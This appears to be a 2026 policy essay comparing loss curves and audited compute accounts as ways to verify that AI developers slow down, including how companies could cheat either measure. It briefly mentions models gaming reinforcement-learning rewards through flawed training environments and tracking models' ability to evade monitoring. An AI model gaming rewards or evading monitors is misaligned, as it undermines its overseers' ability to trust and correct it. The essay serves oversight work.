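Loss would have been a badly misleading measure of OpenAI's pace for most of the past three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI was improving its models after pretraining, mainly by training them to reason at length before they answered, but from the loss curve alone it seemed to have nearly stopped.

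Since early 2026, the mismatch has reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, but that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how effectively they use a long output, and that progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. If they are right, a developer could slow down on one measure while speeding up on the other.

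Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less likely that the break is purely an artefact.

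### Common limits, and the objections to them

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss curves record past training, but a limit of this kind would commit developers to a minimum loss for future models. If a company had promised not to train a model with a loss below 0.72, an outsider who could test its best model might be able to show with a single measurement that it had broken the promise.

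*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists. Scores are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to tests of specific dangers, and leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The first difficulty arises partly because loss is averaged over tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 76 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their losses are 0.76 and 0.95. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different code, so Kaplan warns against comparing the two companies'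 curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Checking whether a single company has slowed doesn't require one, because its scores can be compared with its own earlier scores, provided it keeps the same test and tokenizer.

Cheating is a harder problem, because a developer that wants to look slow only has to make its score worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a company could also train on data that hurts the score in subtler ways, or train for an objective other than predicting the next token, and it might have honest reasons to do either. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks such changes would cost a developer almost nothing.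 To catch them, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

OpenAI's existing figures are probably more trustworthy than those it would produce under a limit. The company has privately tracked perplexity for its own research since at least 2019, and it had no reason to make the results look worse than they were.

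Kaplan's other main objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) puts GPT-4.5's loss at 0.876, so a minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

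Limiting only pretraining might increase the danger. Kaplan expects developers would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores however it gets them. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections greatly weaken a flat loss curve as evidence. Suppose 80% of developers that had slowed would show no improvement in loss over six months, and so would 10% of those that had not slowed, because of ordinary research trouble. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a flat curve would raise a reader's probability that the developer had slowed from 20% to 67%. If another 20% of developers that had not slowed would show a flat curve because they had disguised their progress or moved their effort into reinforcement learning, the ratio falls to 2.7 and the probability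 rises only to 40%.

Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss. They think that leaving out reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that other companies would probably notice the worst cheating and tighten the standard. They worry more that researchers at a developer waiting at a limit could keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run, so that a company that later dropped the limit could catch up very quickly. Nearly every way of slowing down has a similar problem; for example, a developer that moves its chips from research to serving customers can also move them back.

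Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking capability would cover the gap between GPT-4o and o3, although benchmark scores have their own problems with scale and with tests that are no longer informative.

### How a compute account would work

Dean and Larsen's proposal, verified compute allocation disclosures, would measure what goes into research instead of what comes out. It has four steps.

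In the first, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. A research entry records the job's owner, chip type, time window, code and data, as well as the AI agent that started it, if one did. An entry for internal use by staff or agents records the model used and any research jobs that the model launched. An entry for customer traffic records whether the company later uses the material in training.

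The second step is to add up the hours and sort them. The company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, and the ratios it uses can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer serves customers with 60,000 H100s and does capability research on 20,000 newer chips. Research takes 50% of its compute if each new chip counts as three H100s, but 40% if each counts as two. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

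AI systems and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that a workable definition should err towards counting too much, because wrongly including a harmless project matters less than leaving out one that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule, but it would remove any incentive to move chips to safety work or to serving customers. The paper suggests that if reviewers can't agree on borderline cases, the definition could stop exempting narrow safety work and product development.

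In the third step, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen's two example accounts look like this:

| Use of compute | No pacing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

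The second and fourth rows together make up the company's capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

The disclosure would also explain the method, estimate its error, and describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category. The company would pick these at random, weighted by compute. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one capability project. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%, but six disclosures with fresh samples would raise it to 97%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

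In the fourth step, an independent auditor verifies the account.

### Starting in California

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by including the disclosure in their safety frameworks under SB 53. A framework could commit the company to publishing new percentages elsewhere every fortnight, so that missing an update would break the law. The company would still have to explain how the disclosure helps manage catastrophic risk, which seems easy enough if it presents its slowdown as a way to gain time for safety work.

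The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for such a company, and Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. Anthropic is now a listed company, so a false account in its financial reports could bring shareholder lawsuits as well as action by the state. They also expect a board that had to sign the account to check it more thoroughly.

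### Errors and ways to cheat

Dean and Larsen admit that a company could cheat their basic method, but they think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a reported capability share of 20% could really be 26%, which is still far below 66%. A claimed cut from 66% to 62% would prove nothing, because it is smaller than the error. The 6% is Dean and Larsen's own estimate for a system that no company has built yet.

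They list several weaknesses. Executives could lie, and staff could conspire without the leadership knowing. They worry most that a company could use outside compute that does not appear in its accounts or mislabel capability research, because either can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. They would have each company state explicitly that it does neither. Auditors also could not read the traffic of customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data, since the log holds no transcripts of it. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

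The example accounts also give only percentages, so they would not reveal growth in total compute that cancelled out a cut in the share used for capability work. Each disclosure should therefore include total compute, or at least its growth since the first disclosure.

Physical measurements might eventually make it harder to leave chips out of the log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a chip while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector that had learned only the pattern of permitted work (idling and running models) found all 188 episodes of hidden training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an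 hour, so a large data centre would need some way to combine the signals. The operator could also defeat the detector by secretly training during the initial recording. And detecting training doesn't show whether its purpose is safety or capability, so this method is better suited to verifying a complete halt to training than a change in the share of compute given to each.

David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that such tools aren't ready to deploy. For now, an auditor would depend mainly on the company's own logs and staff.

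### The two disclosures compared

| Question | Loss curve | Audited compute account |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Share of compute that goes to capability research |
| One model or the company? | One model at a time, including unreleased ones if the developer chooses | The company |
| Before or after? | After pretraining, unless the developer has agreed to a limit | After each two-week period |
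| Who reads it? | The public | The public reads the shares, the auditor the logs |
| Who checks it? | Nobody at present | An independent auditor |

The compute account is more useful for the last question, but its public part could easily have failed to show Anthropic's six-week delay. If the company used the chips freed by the delay for other capability research, the published share would not change. The logs would be much more useful because they record when each job ran, so an auditor could confirm that no large pretraining run began before January.

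An auditor could also check Anthropic's 14-day wait by searching the log for research jobs that the new model launched in its first two weeks. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a delay in internal use needs compute accounts, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

OpenAI's September pause might have shown up in the published figures too. If the paused jobs normally took 40% of the company's compute and those chips sat idle for 11 days, the idle share in an account for the 14 days from 20 September would have risen from 7% to about 38%. If OpenAI had instead given the chips to other research, the account would have shown little or no change, and the pause would also have slowed the company less.

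A loss curve alone would not have revealed either slowdown. Anthropic's next model might appear six weeks later than planned, but readers don't know the planned date. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, and even at the recent rate the loss falls by less than 0.005 in that time.

### What current proposals would add

Amodei's principles for pacing the frontier include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post also raises the idea, while OpenAI's essay on perplexity names no outside check. Embedded evaluators could read the loss of an unreleased model and ask about changes to the training schedule, so they would fill many of the gaps in both disclosures.

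Evaluators may not be free to publish what they see. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained the company's loss figures, though he has no private information. If he is right, outsiders had the figures weeks before the public did and could not share them. A company and its evaluators could agree in advance to publish a short statement that would reveal almost nothing about methods, for instance that no pretraining run above 10^26 operations began before 1 January.

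A voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September also provides for audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

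These audits could help verify a slowdown if the companies agreed to have the auditors check for one. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm that a company has good internal controls without confirming that it trains fewer models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes that discussing the use of perplexity can help the companies establish the safety standards and best practices they promised under the accord.

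*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations could give the regulator a record of how quickly each company's models improve.
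- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A series of applications would show the timing of planned releases, but a company could still use a model internally before it applied.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

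Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would reveal the most about a developer's pace. To enforce its limit on the growth of capabilities, regulators would have to choose a way to measure that growth, which would settle the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan, at least for legal purposes. But none of the three proposals is law, and most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

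### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers' main objection is that disclosure helps their rivals. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this. The objection is valid, because the new figures showed every competitor that OpenAI's pretraining was improving again after several years of hardly any improvement, which might persuade some of them to invest more in pretraining.

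The most revealing figures are also the most sensitive. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute. The chart would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms, which would help readers interpret a fall in reported compute. Competitors could also learn from it how far OpenAI's methods had advanced.

Compute accounts are easier to defend on this point, because a company can report a capability share of 20% without revealing anything about how its research works. The share doesn't need to be precise either, since a figure rounded to the nearest ten percentage points would still show a fall from 70% to 20%. Rounding would hide small changes, but the audit probably couldn't confirm those anyway.

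The logs pose a greater security risk than the published figures. A database that lists every research job, with its code, data and owner, would be an attractive target for spies, and so would the auditor's computers. Auditors could work on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, much as METR did at Anthropic. This would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, and the public would have to trust the auditor.

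Disclosure might also make the race worse. A developer that learns it is behind may hurry, and one that learns its rival has slowed may see a chance to get ahead. Dean and Larsen expect the opposite, at least as evidence of danger grows. They think that if a company can prove it is holding back, others can slow down too without fearing that they are the only ones, which could start a "race to the top".

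A little evidence supports their view. OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later, saying he was "responding in kind". But both companies had already called for developers to coordinate their pace, so the exchange is weak evidence of how a company that opposes a slowdown would respond.
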